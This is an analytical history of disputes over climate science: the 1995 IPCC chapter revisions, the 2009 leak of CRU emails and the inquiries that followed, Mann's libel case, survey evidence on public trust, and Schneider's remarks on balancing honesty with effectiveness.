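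To test whether a suspected cause is affecting the climate, researchers run a climate model that includes it and map the predicted temperature changes by latitude and height. They then calculate how closely the observed changes resemble the predicted ones. If the cause is growing stronger, the resemblance should increase over the years. The researchers also check how often a similar increase occurs by chance in simulations without that cause. Santer, Taylor and colleagues (1996) found in *A search for human influences on the thermal structure of the atmosphere* that the resemblance between models and observations had increased from 1963 to 1987, and judged it likely that human activity was partly responsible.

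Earlier models included only carbon dioxide and matched observed temperatures poorly. They implied about 1°C of warming over the century, roughly twice the real figure, and placed too much of it in the Northern Hemisphere. Edwards and Schneider (1997) explain in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the fit improved greatly once modellers added sulphate aerosols, the cooling particles from burning coal and oil, which are concentrated in the north. Edwards and Schneider put the chance that the new match was a coincidence at roughly 10%.

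That figure depends on knowing how much the climate varies naturally, which was the weakest part of the method. The simulations used to estimate this left out changes in the sun and in volcanic eruptions, so they probably understated natural variation and made the match look more significant than it was. Several of the chapter's authors had warned about this in a paper that was still unpublished when they drafted the chapter. The warning also applied to claims that the warming was natural, because nobody could make those with confidence without knowing the size of natural variation. Lewin (2012), however, in *Hidden history about Madrid 1995*, a history sympathetic to the critics, treats the paper as invalidating every claim of attribution.

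### Three days in Madrid

Delegates met in Madrid from 27 to 29 November 1995 to approve the report's summary and accept its chapters. They had received a draft of chapter 8 dated 9 October. John Houghton, the British physicist who co-chaired the meeting, recalled in Nature in 2008 that several governments, especially the United States, had complained beforehand that the summary at the start of the chapter did not quite match the conclusions at the end. In its comments, the US government wrote that it was essential that "the chapter authors be prevailed upon to modify their text" after the discussions.

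Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the opposition and wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. The draft summary called the evidence from patterns "more convincing", and the two countries asked for "some preliminary evidence" instead. Participants at the meeting argued about this for an hour and a half and settled on "more convincing recent evidence".

The chair also set up a small group to discuss chapter 8 with its authors. A Kenyan delegate who had proposed dropping the chapter joined the group, but Saudi Arabia stayed away. When the Saudis objected again in the full session, the Kenyan said that he too came from a small delegation but had managed to attend, and that he now supported the chapter. Stephen Schneider, who sat beside the Kenyan delegate in the group, tells this story from memory and clearly enjoys it.

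On the last evening, the delegates considered describing the human influence on climate as "appreciable", "measurable" or "detectable". Houghton remembers the British delegate proposing "discernible", to applause. Santer (2010), in *Guest commentary from Ben Santer*, credits the word to Bert Bolin, the Swedish chairman of the IPCC. The meeting ended at twenty past midnight, shortly before the building closed. Participants disagree about who suggested the report's most famous word, so we should be careful with their memories of what else the meeting decided in its final minutes.

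### What Santer changed

Santer then spent two days in a hotel room in England revising the chapter, according to an August 1996 article in Physics Today, the magazine of AIP, the American Institute of Physics. He had comments from October and November to deal with, including a stack that he had first seen on arriving in Madrid. The printed report appeared the following spring. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of businesses opposed to immediate action on emissions, compared it with the October draft and circulated a nine-page complaint about "scientific cleansing". These were the main differences:

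| October draft | Published chapter |
|---|---|
| Asked when scientists would detect and unambiguously attribute human-induced change, the authors answered "We do not know" | The answer "must be subjective"; some scientists think no answer is possible yet, while others think detection has already happened |
| "Few if any" would argue that unambiguous attribution had occurred | "Few" would argue that "completely unambiguous" attribution had occurred |
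| No study had positively attributed any of the change to human causes | Deleted, with the rest of the concluding summary |
| No study had measured the size of the human effect | Kept, in other words |
| No study of carbon dioxide alone had shown clear evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause | Deleted |
| Taken together, the results "point towards a human influence on climate" | Kept |

In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, an email to his fellow authors, Santer (1996) explained the most conspicuous changes. Chapter 8 was the only chapter in the volume with a summary at the beginning and another at the end. Reviewers had called this redundant, so he cut the second summary and moved about half of its contents elsewhere. He replaced "We do not know" because it was a single answer to two questions. Scientists disagreed about whether they had detected an unusual change, but they agreed that nobody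 had unambiguously attributed it to humans.

The second reason is a good one, and the new passage is more informative than the old. The first reason explains why Santer removed a section but not why a particular sentence had to go. The most damaging complaint in the Global Climate Coalition's *The IPCC* (1996) is that the published summary reports growing confidence from studies of patterns but no longer includes the statement that none of those studies had positively attributed the change to humans. Santer replied, correctly, that about 20% of the chapter was about uncertainty. This does not fully answer the objection, because a reader can get through several pages of caveats without learning what the deleted sentence contained.

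Frederick Seitz took the complaint to the Wall Street Journal on 12 June in *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996). Seitz was a physicist who had led the National Academy of Sciences and now chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". In the first deleted sentence he quoted, the authors had written that there was no clear evidence that greenhouse gases were the cause. He did not mention that this referred only to studies of carbon dioxide without aerosols, although the coalition had said so in its document. Readers would have thought that the authors had once said this about all the evidence and then hidden it.

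### Did the rules allow it?

The critics' best argument is that the chapter was changed after the summary was approved. Delegates who approve a summary certify that it agrees with the chapters. This protects readers only if the chapters then stay the same, because authors who can rewrite a chapter to fit the summary can make any summary agree with it. At Madrid, officials with strong interests in the outcome helped to word the summary, and one powerful government had asked in advance for the chapter to change. Most of the changes that critics listed made the authors sound less doubtful, and nobody reviewed the final text. Nature's editors, who sided with the IPCC, also saw some evidence of "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions.

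Santer and 40 colleagues answered in the Wall Street Journal on 25 June that the rules had *required* him to respond to the comments. Bolin, Houghton and their Brazilian colleague Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho wrote separately that the meeting had accepted the chapter on condition that the authors revise it. The coalition did not really deny that Houghton had announced something of the kind, but objected that he had done so after midnight, when most delegates had gone, and that the meeting had no power to change the IPCC's rules.

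Edwards and Schneider read the rules and concluded that they neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. This concession carries some weight because Schneider had taken part in the Madrid discussions and strongly supported Santer. Santer therefore overstated his case in his letter. Seitz also overstated his when he wrote that nothing in the rules permitted such changes and treated this as proof of a violation.

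It is also unclear which version of the chapter the full IPCC accepted in Rome two weeks later. Edwards and Schneider write that it accepted the revised chapter. According to Lewin, only the October draft was available there. Santer told Physics Today that he had delivered his changes before the Rome meeting, so both accounts could be right if nobody passed the new version on to the delegates.

The best evidence for Santer is that none of the 96 countries at Madrid challenged the changes or the procedure, as the IPCC's leaders pointed out in *Reply to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters*, published in the Journal that July. Saudi Arabia had fought over single words for three days and had good reason to protest if it thought the IPCC had cheated. The October draft also already contained the main conclusion. *Warming by committee*, a 1996 comment in Prospect, seems about right in saying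 that changing the main text to match the summary was odd but not scandalous.

The IPCC changed its rules in 1999 and assigned senior scientists, called review editors, to oversee how each chapter's authors handle comments. Under the current procedure, authors may still alter an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, but they must list the changes in writing (IPCC, 2024). The critics' logical objection therefore still applies, although anyone can now see what the authors altered. If Santer had published such a list in December 1995, the coalition would have had much less to reveal.

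### A political charge against a scientific finding

Santer had not recommended a carbon tax, an emissions target or any other policy, so he had not engaged in advocacy by the definition used for Hansen. Seitz did engage in advocacy, as he was entitled to, when he used the chapter to argue about policy. He warned that carbon taxes and limits on growth would almost certainly do great economic damage, and proposed that governments abandon the IPCC's scientific assessments if the panel could not follow its own procedures.

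The finding mattered to policy anyway. On 17 July 1996 Timothy Wirth, a senior State Department official who had arranged Hansen's hearing when he was a senator, announced that the United States would support binding limits on emissions, and he quoted the IPCC report at length. Until then the official American position had been that the science was too uncertain for binding limits, so anyone who reported less uncertainty weakened the case against limits, whatever their own views on policy.

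One of the coalition's complaints does identify a value judgement. The revised chapter distinguished "practically meaningful" attribution from "statistically unambiguous" attribution, and the coalition objected that scientists should not suggest which of these policymakers should act on. Richard Rudner's argument about inductive risk supports the coalition up to a point, but by the same argument, insisting on unambiguous proof is also a value judgement. From the phrase "balance of evidence", readers can at least tell which standard the scientists used, and it is close to the one used in civil courts.

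The dispute cost Santer most of a summer's research and, he wrote, harmed his family's well-being. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, a consortium of research universities, defended him and argued that scientists should settle scientific questions in journals and leave the media for debates about policy. That is reasonable advice for a dispute about data, but Santer could hardly have answered a newspaper's charge of dishonesty in a journal that its readers never saw. When the Wall Street Journal printed his reply, it left out the names of his 40 co-signatories, and it cut more than half of the letter from the IPCC's leaders.

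A similar dispute now concerns Friederike Otto, a climate scientist at Imperial College London and an author of the chapter on extreme weather in the IPCC's next assessment. She also co-founded World Weather Attribution, a group that estimates how much climate change contributed to particular disasters. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* reports that people suing fossil fuel companies have used such estimates, and that Roger Pielke Jr thinks her selection could damage the IPCC's reputation. Pielke (2025), in *A Takeover of the IPCC*, also objects to the method, because he expects the chapter to move away from the IPCC's traditional search for long-term changes in weather statistics. Santer's critics concentrated on changes he had made to a text, whereas Pielke is objecting to the choice of author and the method before the chapter has appeared.

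### Do scientists err on the side of caution?

Other critics think the IPCC's reports are too timid. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate how fast and how severely the climate will change, particularly in IPCC assessments of the physical science. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to the value scientists place on restraint, moderation and freedom from emotion, which leads them to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. Their examples include predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

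Sea level is probably the clearest example of how procedure can have this effect. In 2007 the IPCC published a range for sea-level rise by the end of the century that left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the ocean. The IPCC had found too little published research to estimate that acceleration, and it openly acknowledged this. It was following the rule about relying on published work, and the philosopher Gregor Betz would probably approve of its limiting the claim to what it could support. But the omission made the top of the range lower than many experts thought prudent, and an engineer who relied on that range might have built a sea wall too low.

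The case for a general bias is weaker. An unbiased forecaster will be too low about half the time, so a list of underestimates proves little without a count of all the forecasts. If a panel makes 20 independent projections, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that at least 12 are too low is about 25%. The chance of at least 15 is about 2%, so that result would be hard to attribute to luck. But climate projections are not independent, since one missing process can make several of them wrong together.

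Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have sometimes overestimated too, but think this is less common. In 1990 the IPCC projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the panel had assumed. The best-known error in the IPCC's 2007 report exaggerated how quickly Himalayan glaciers would melt.

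The 1995 finding can support either side. In 1990 the IPCC expected unequivocal detection to take a decade or more, and in 2001 it drew a much stronger conclusion than in 1995, so its original timetable looks fairly accurate. But if Gavin Schmidt's later verdict on Hansen's testimony is right, the IPCC reached its 1995 finding at least seven years late. Still, Santer's co-authors had good reason to distrust the estimates of natural variability they had.

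The Madrid meeting did not clearly push the text towards caution either. Any country can hold up a summary by refusing to agree, which should favour weak wording, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried hard to use that power. They got the word "recent" added to the text, along with a footnote recording their dissent, which they later withdrew.

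## The leaked emails of 2009 and their effect on trust

After the attack on Ben Santer's chapter, critics of the IPCC turned to the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. Thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from "proxies", natural records such as tree rings, which vary with the warmth of the growing season. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies and concluded that the late twentieth century was the warmest period of those thousand years. Their graph was fairly flat for nine centuries and then rose steeply, hence its name, and the IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in mining, and the economist Ross McKitrick argued that Mann's statistical method tended to produce that shape and that the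 result depended too heavily on a few trees. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council accepted part of this criticism. It was confident that recent decades were warmer than any comparable period in four centuries and less sure about earlier times, though it found Mann's conclusion plausible. Both sides tended to exaggerate the stakes, because a warm Middle Ages would not show what has warmed the planet since 1950.

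### The release

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia had only three full-time academics, but it maintained one of the world's three main records of land temperature and also reconstructed past climates from tree rings. In November 2009 somebody, whom police never identified, copied more than 1,000 emails and about 3,000 other documents from its backup server. On 17 November an anonymous poster on The Air Vent, a sceptical blog, offered readers a selection and wrote that climate science was "too important to be kept under wraps". Within days the story was in newspapers around the world, shortly before governments met in Copenhagen on 7 December hoping to agree on a new climate treaty.

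Phil Jones, the unit's director, had written or received most of the emails that caused trouble, and stepped aside while the university investigated. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports that Jones and Mann received death threats, that Jones considered suicide, and that Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists.

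Jones estimated that the published emails were about 0.1% of those he had written. Whoever released them had probably picked the ones that looked worst. Emails selected this way can prove that a scientist once did something, but they are poor evidence of how often it happened.

Three British inquiries reported in 2010: a committee of MPs in March, a panel of scientists led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh in April, and a review led by Sir Muir Russell, a retired senior civil servant, in July. The university had commissioned the last two. In the United States, Penn State University investigated Mann, who worked there at the time, and the Environmental Protection Agency studied the emails because opponents of its greenhouse gas rules had cited them.

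### "Hide the decline"

In November 1999 Jones told colleagues that he had just used "Mike's Nature trick" on a graph, applying it to his colleague Keith Briffa's data from 1961 onwards "to hide the decline". "Mike" was Mann, and the journal Nature had published the 1998 reconstruction. The decline was in the temperature that Briffa's trees seemed to indicate. Many people thought Jones meant a decline in global temperature, but thermometers showed no such decline.

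Tree rings from Briffa's northern sites matched thermometer readings well from the late nineteenth century until about 1960. After that, thermometer readings rose but the tree rings did not reflect the warming, a mismatch that researchers call divergence. For a graph on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones cut Briffa's line off at 1960 and continued it with thermometer readings. He also added thermometer readings to the other lines from 1981. Readers saw continuous lines rising to the present and could not tell where the proxy data stopped.

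Divergence matters because if tree rings did not reflect the warmth of the late twentieth century, they may also have missed warm periods before thermometers. Lord Lawson, a former British finance minister who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank critical of climate policy, raised this objection with the MPs. The older rings may still be reliable if the cause of the mismatch is specific to recent decades, but readers can consider that possibility only if the graph shows the mismatch.

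The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) rejected the charge of conspiracy. "Trick" meant a neat way of doing something, which even Lawson accepted. The MPs read "hide the decline" as shorthand for "discarding data known to be erroneous", and pointed out that Jones had published papers about the mismatch between tree measurements and temperature, including one in Nature in 1998. The MPs' reading is too generous, because the tree measurements were not erroneous. They had stopped tracking temperature, and the graph concealed this.

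Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, saw nothing wrong in principle with cutting a series short or joining it to thermometer data, but they found Jones's graph misleading because he had not explained either step in the picture, the caption or the text. They did not find the equivalent graph in the IPCC's 2007 report misleading, because the report discussed divergence openly.

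McIntyre told the review that the trick was "merely the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". RealClimate, a blog whose contributors include Mann, complained from the other side that Russell's team had called the 1999 cover graph iconic when no blog seemed to have mentioned it before the leak. The complaint is fair about the cover, which probably misled very few people, but Russell and colleagues also had in mind a similar graph in the IPCC's 2001 report, which had many more readers.

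Penn State cleared Mann on all four charges it considered. It found "no substance to the allegation" against him, according to Skeptical Science, but called him careless for sharing other researchers' unpublished papers without their permission.

### Requests for data

Warwick Hughes, a freelance earth scientist in Australia, asked Jones for the weather station data behind CRU's temperature record. Jones refused, asking why he should hand over 25 years of work when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Much of what scientists do with each other's work is look for errors, so this was an especially bad reason to refuse.

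Jones and the university had better reasons for not releasing the data. Most of the raw data was already available from an American archive. Some national weather services had supplied the rest on condition that CRU did not pass it on. When the university asked for permission to publish, seven countries refused and about half had not replied by March 2010. The unit was also tiny, and in July 2009 alone it received 61 requests under Britain's freedom of information laws. Lawson replied that the surge in requests came after CRU had refused earlier ones. He was right about the order of events. There had been four requests concerning CRU in 2007 and two in 2008, and the most damaging emails date from those years or earlier.

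In February 2005, a month after the Freedom of Information Act took effect, Jones wrote that if two of his critics ever heard of the law, he thought he would "delete the file" of station data "rather than send to anyone". In May 2008 David Holland, a British critic of the IPCC, asked for Briffa's correspondence about the panel's 2007 report. Jones then asked Mann to delete any emails with Briffa about the report, and said that others would do the same. In December he told Santer and several colleagues that he had "deleted loads of emails" about two months earlier.

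To check whether the secrecy hid a flaw in the temperature record, Russell's team downloaded station data from public sources and calculated the trend themselves. They got much the same result with different selections of stations, and with or without the adjustments that researchers make when a station moves or changes its instruments. The MPs added that two American groups had found similar warming with their own methods, and that satellite records, which use entirely different data, agreed. The temperature record would therefore have held up if outsiders had been allowed to inspect it.

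Both inquiries nevertheless criticised CRU for its lack of openness. The MPs thought Jones had followed common practice in his field by not publishing raw data or computer code, but they wanted that practice to change. Their chairman, Phil Willis, explained in UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010) that governments would spend trillions of pounds on the basis of this science. Russell and colleagues found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" and evidence that someone might have deleted emails so that they would be unavailable if requested later. They blamed the university's managers as well as the scientists.

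In January 2010 the deputy information commissioner told the press that the university had not dealt with Holland's requests as the law required, but that the six-month time limit for prosecution had passed. The MPs criticised his office for saying more than it could support before it had investigated, but agreed that there was prima facie evidence of a breach. The commissioner's decision that July, *University of East Anglia* (2010), records that the university had answered one request about the IPCC too late and others not at all. ICO (2011), a later ruling, dealt with station data that CRU had sent to a researcher at Georgia Tech. The commissioner rejected the university's arguments that releasing the data would harm international relations and the interests of those who supplied it. This weakens the claim that agreements with foreign weather services had prevented CRU from releasing data.

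### Journals and reviewers

In 2003 the journal Climate Research published a review by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas of 240 earlier studies, which concluded that recent temperatures were not unprecedented in the past millennium. Many climate scientists thought the paper was badly flawed, partly because it mixed evidence about rainfall with evidence about temperature. Jones wrote to Mann that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of "this troublesome editor", Chris de Freitas, who had accepted the paper.

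Russell and colleagues concluded that the strong reaction was understandable and did not put undue pressure on the journal. Four reviewers had seen the paper and none had recommended rejecting it, which counts in de Freitas's favor. But the publisher admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions, and the editor-in-chief resigned when the publisher would not let him say in print that peer review had failed. Patrick Michaels, the climatologist who had debated Hansen in 1998, cited this case when he disputed the verdict in The Wall Street Journal.

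The review relied heavily on an essay it had commissioned from Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Horton wrote that angry exchanges are common in contested fields and that it is entirely normal for outsiders to warn an editor about a paper. His essay is useful evidence of how scientists behave, but it does not settle how they should behave. An editor who is told that a paper is wrong can check the claim, whereas a threat to boycott the journal until he leaves gives him a reason to reject similar papers whether or not they are wrong. Any scientist may refuse to work with a journal, but a group of leading scientists who do so together can make it hard for a minority view to get published.

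In the most quoted email on this subject, sent in July 2004, Jones told Mann that he couldn't see two papers being in the next IPCC report, and that he and a colleague would find some way to exclude them, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". One was by McKitrick and Michaels, who had questioned CRU's temperature record. Jones told the MPs that he had only meant the papers were not very good. The review found no misuse of the IPCC process, since Jones was one of a large group of authors and could not decide the wording alone. The published report did discuss the paper by McKitrick and Michaels, though only to dismiss its conclusion. The threat had no effect, but Jones, an IPCC author, had judged the papers unfit for the report before the assessment was properly under way.

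Other charges look much weaker in context. In 2003 Briffa, who edited the journal Holocene, asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper. He already had one strongly negative review and had been waiting months for another. When the second was less hostile, he invited the authors to revise and resubmit. In 2009 Jones complained to the University of Hull about Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, who edited a journal that published sceptical papers. She had just emailed officials, accusing CRU of potentially serious scientific fraud. Her head of department replied that he would want to protect an academic's freedom to be contrary, and Jones let the matter drop.

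### Did the inquiries look hard enough?

In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for Lawson's foundation, Montford argues that the British inquiries were hurried and had unclear terms of reference, and that too little care was taken to choose balanced panels. CRU had helped to suggest the papers that Oxburgh's panel would read. In his blog post *Muir Russell Skipped Jones' Interviews* (2010), McIntyre complains that Russell did not attend the first interview with the CRU scientists, and that members of Russell's team used it to ask about the thermometer record but not about tree rings or the IPCC. By McIntyre's count, only 25 of the emails mentioned the thermometer record.

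Some of this criticism is persuasive. The MPs held only one day of hearings because an election was near, and they left the quality of the science to Oxburgh. His panel found no deliberate scientific malpractice, though it criticised some of CRU's statistics. Russell's team declined to give any opinion on whether the research was correct, and its attempt to examine the full archive of emails largely failed. None of the inquiries established whether the tree-ring reconstructions were right. But Russell's team did put the charge about peer review to Jones in April, and its own test of the temperature record was a real check that anyone could repeat. The inquiries were also hardly a whitewash, given what they wrote about openness.

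George Monbiot, a British environmental journalist, called for Jones's resignation soon after the leak. In *Filth and Fury*, Monbiot (2010) decided on balance that he had been wrong and that Jones should keep his job, "but only just". He still thought Jones had written some very stupid things and might have broken the law.

### The glacier error and the review of the IPCC

While the emails were in the news, critics found a serious mistake in the IPCC's 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, a claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner. Glaciologists considered this impossible. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors had not dealt properly with their comments. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

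The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council reported in August that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. It recommended rules on conflicts of interest, stronger oversight of how authors respond to reviewers, and more consistent language about uncertainty. It also found that the 2007 volume had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. This finding criticized the IPCC's conclusions more directly than anything the email inquiries produced, although far fewer people remember it.

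### Mann's libel case

In 2012 Rand Simberg, on a Competitive Enterprise Institute blog, and Mark Steyn, on a National Review blog, accused Mann of scientific misconduct and compared him with Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach guilty of child sexual abuse. Mann sued, and in 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to stop the case. Justice Samuel Alito objected because he thought the case raised serious questions about the freedom to criticise "opposing advocacy" in harsh language.

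In February 2024 a jury in Washington found that both writers had defamed Mann. Scientific American's *Embattled Climate Scientist Michael Mann Wins $1 Million in Defamation Lawsuit* reported the result as a victory, and Mann, quoted in Axios' *Climate scientist wins defamation case against conservative writers* (2024), called it a victory for scientists everywhere. But almost all of the $1 million was punitive, and Steyn's manager pointed out that the jury had awarded Mann a single dollar for actual harm. A judge had ruled in 2021 that the two organisations were not liable.

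The Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc* records that in March 2025 the trial judge, Alfred Irving, cut the punitive damages against Steyn from $1 million to $5,000. Eight days later he penalised Mann for "bad faith litigation tactics". In a chart of the research funding Mann had lost because of the posts, his lawyers had shown the jury a figure of $9,713,924 when the correct amount was $112,000. In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider, writing that the lawyers' explanations strained credulity and that Mann was ultimately responsible for presenting the facts of his case truthfully.

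By March 2025 Mann owed the people and organisations he had sued more than $530,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In May the judge ordered him to pay another $477,000 towards the legal costs of Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Mann (2025) correctly stresses in *Update on NRO Defamation Litigation* that the finding of defamation still stands. The sanctions concerned grant money and have no bearing on the hockey stick. But Mann had sued to defend his reputation for honesty with numbers, and the court ruled that his side had misled the jury about a grant figure.

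### What the emails did to public trust

Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults in the autumn of 2008 and another 1,001 around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the leak. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by nine points to 74%, but far more people still trusted scientists than weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) or the mainstream media (36%).

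In the second survey they also asked about the emails. Only 29% of adults had heard of them, and 84% of those had followed the story at least a little. Among these followers, 53% said it had given them less trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% had more trust. As a share of all adults, those who lost trust were:

0.29 × 0.84 × 0.53 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Of the conservatives who followed the story, 80% said they had lost trust, compared with 9% of the liberals. Age, sex, income, education and race together explained about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Adding political views and broader values, such as how strongly people favoured individualism over equality, raised this to 57%.

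Jon Krosnick, who ran a long series of surveys at Stanford, thought that scientists were overreacting. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that in June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing something about the emails, but 71% of those could recall no details. Only 9% of all Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. Thirteen percent said the mistakes in the IPCC report showed that the panel's reports should not be trusted.

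| | Leiserowitz and colleagues | Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group |
|---|---|---|
| **When** | About six weeks after the leak | About seven months after |
| **Had heard of the emails** | 29% | About a third |
| **What people judged** | Whether the story had changed their own trust | Whether the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted |
| **Unfavourable answer, as a share of all adults** | About 13% | 9% |

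As shares of the whole population, Leiserowitz's 13% and Krosnick's 9% are not far apart. The remaining gap could easily come from differences in the questions. Somebody whose trust slipped from strong to moderate would count towards the 13% but probably not the 9%. Somebody who had never trusted climate scientists might tell Krosnick that the emails proved they were untrustworthy, but tell Leiserowitz's team that nothing had changed. Time may also have contributed to the gap, since people had seven months to forget.

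People are also poor judges of what changed their minds. In a 1977 paper, psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when asked for a reason. A conservative who already doubted climate scientists in 2008 might likewise say in 2010 that the emails had lowered his trust, because they were a respectable reason for a view he already held. The huge gap between conservatives and liberals could mean that many people were reporting their general opinion of climate science, or that the story had changed mostly conservative minds. Surveying the same people before and after the leak could have separated these explanations, but neither study did that.

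Much of the fall in trust between 2008 and 2010 may have had causes other than the emails. Other polls had found falling belief in global warming months before the leak, so the emails cannot have started the decline. Unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10%, and people who are worried about their jobs tend to worry less about distant problems. The second survey also came at the end of a cold December with record snow in parts of the country. According to Big Think, Krosnick suggested that cooler weather had led some people to conclude that warming had stopped. But weather cannot explain the earlier part of the decline, since November 2009 was the third-warmest November on record in the United States.

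Party politics is a more likely cause of the divided response. Many voters decide what to think about a complicated subject by looking at which party supports it. The Democrats had just won the White House and pushed a climate bill through the House of Representatives, so conservatives had more reason than before to see climate science as the other side's cause. The emails then gave Republican politicians and sympathetic broadcasters something specific to cite, so it may be impossible to separate the effect of the scandal from that of the people who publicised it.

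Leiserowitz and colleagues report that trust in what scientists say about the environment fell 11% between two identically worded polls taken two weeks apart in 2009. This is some evidence for a sharper effect, since a recession could hardly have caused such a drop in two weeks. But different organisations ran the polls, and differences in method alone can move such figures by several points.

### How long it lasted

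By May 2011, the share of Americans who thought the world was warming had risen back to 64%, regaining about half of the earlier drop, and trust in scientists was at 76%. In a 2014 paper, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith reported that Google searches for sceptical phrases spiked sharply after the leak and the glacier error, but they found no sign of an effect beyond a few months.

Krosnick's group emphasises that 72% of Americans put at least moderate trust in scientists' statements on the environment in 2006, and 74% did in 2020. Two surveys fourteen years apart can show that there was no permanent loss of trust, but they cannot support the group's other claim, that trust never wavered in between.

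Most television weather presenters knew some science, and their reaction to the emails mattered more than most people's because many Americans got what little they heard about climate from them. Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011), in *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, surveyed 571 presenters in January and February 2010. About 82% had heard of the emails, nearly three times the figure for the public. Of those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was *not* happening, 2% said it had made them more certain that it was, and 56% said it had made no difference.

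Prior opinion again predicted the answers. Among presenters who had followed the story, 74% of those who believed there was no warming said the emails had made them more certain that there was none. So did 25% of those who thought the world was warming, which suggests that the story troubled some people who had no wish to believe it. Professional certificates in meteorology made no significant difference. Followers of the story also trusted climate scientists less than other presenters did, but as Maibach and colleagues acknowledge, distrustful presenters may have been more interested in the story. They did the survey near the height of the scandal and did not establish whether the doubts lasted.

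### Partisanship in private

None of the most quoted emails recommends a policy, so Jones and Briffa were no more engaged in advocacy than Santer had been. People were outraged by how the scientists appeared to have conducted their research. Among Americans who followed the story, 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse, and 66% agreed that they had conspired to suppress research they disagreed with. The inquiries rejected both charges, but the emails about deleting files and keeping papers out made the charges easy to believe.

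Russell and colleagues described two hostile camps. CRU's scientists called their critics or their critics' work "prat, dishonest, appalling, rubbish and crap", and defended one another. Their anger is understandable, since some critics had attacked their honesty, but the review thought it might have blinded some of them to valid criticism, which would be a failure of neutrality in research. Jones treated a request for data as a hostile act, which made him appear to have something to hide.

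Some of the private emails showed concern about uncertainty rather than partisanship. In September 1999, two months before the "trick" email, Briffa warned that reconstructions of the distant past were much less reliable than they appeared. In 2006 he was trying to find a graph for the IPCC that would express the uncertainty honestly and still be clear. Readers who saw only the famous phrases had no way of knowing this, which was another drawback of keeping the discussion private.

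CRU had little to lose by publishing a list of its stations and its computer code, because most of the station data was already public and the temperature trend held up when others checked it. Publishing them would not have satisfied everyone, since some of the requests were probably meant to harass, and people who thought climate science was a hoax would have found another reason to think so. We also can't tell from the surveys whether open advocacy would have done less damage, because nobody asked the public what it would have thought of the same scientists if they had campaigned for a policy and shared their data.

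## The argument among climate scientists over recommending policy

The scientists in the leaked emails were partisan in private. By the time the emails leaked, climate scientists had been arguing publicly for twenty years about how openly they could press for action. The most quoted remark in that argument comes from Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who defended Hansen in 1989.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

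In October 1989 the magazine Discover printed an interview in which Schneider described two conflicting obligations. As scientists, he and his colleagues promise to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which he said requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

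Critics usually left out the last sentence of Schneider's statement. ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009), which gives the passage in full, mentions an attack on Schneider in a Detroit editorial. In March 1996, Julian Simon, an economist who thought environmentalists far too gloomy, even attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", in APS News, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed, but he kept using part of the real quotation without its ending.

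Schneider replied in the same newspaper that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time to cover every caveat (what he meant by "being honest") or every plausible threat (what he meant by "being effective"). He was probably telling the truth about his intentions, and the missing sentence does change the meaning of the passage. But most readers would take "honest" in its ordinary sense, and a scientist shouldn't balance that kind of honesty against anything. Hoping to be both honest and effective is also little help to someone who has ninety seconds on television and can't manage both.

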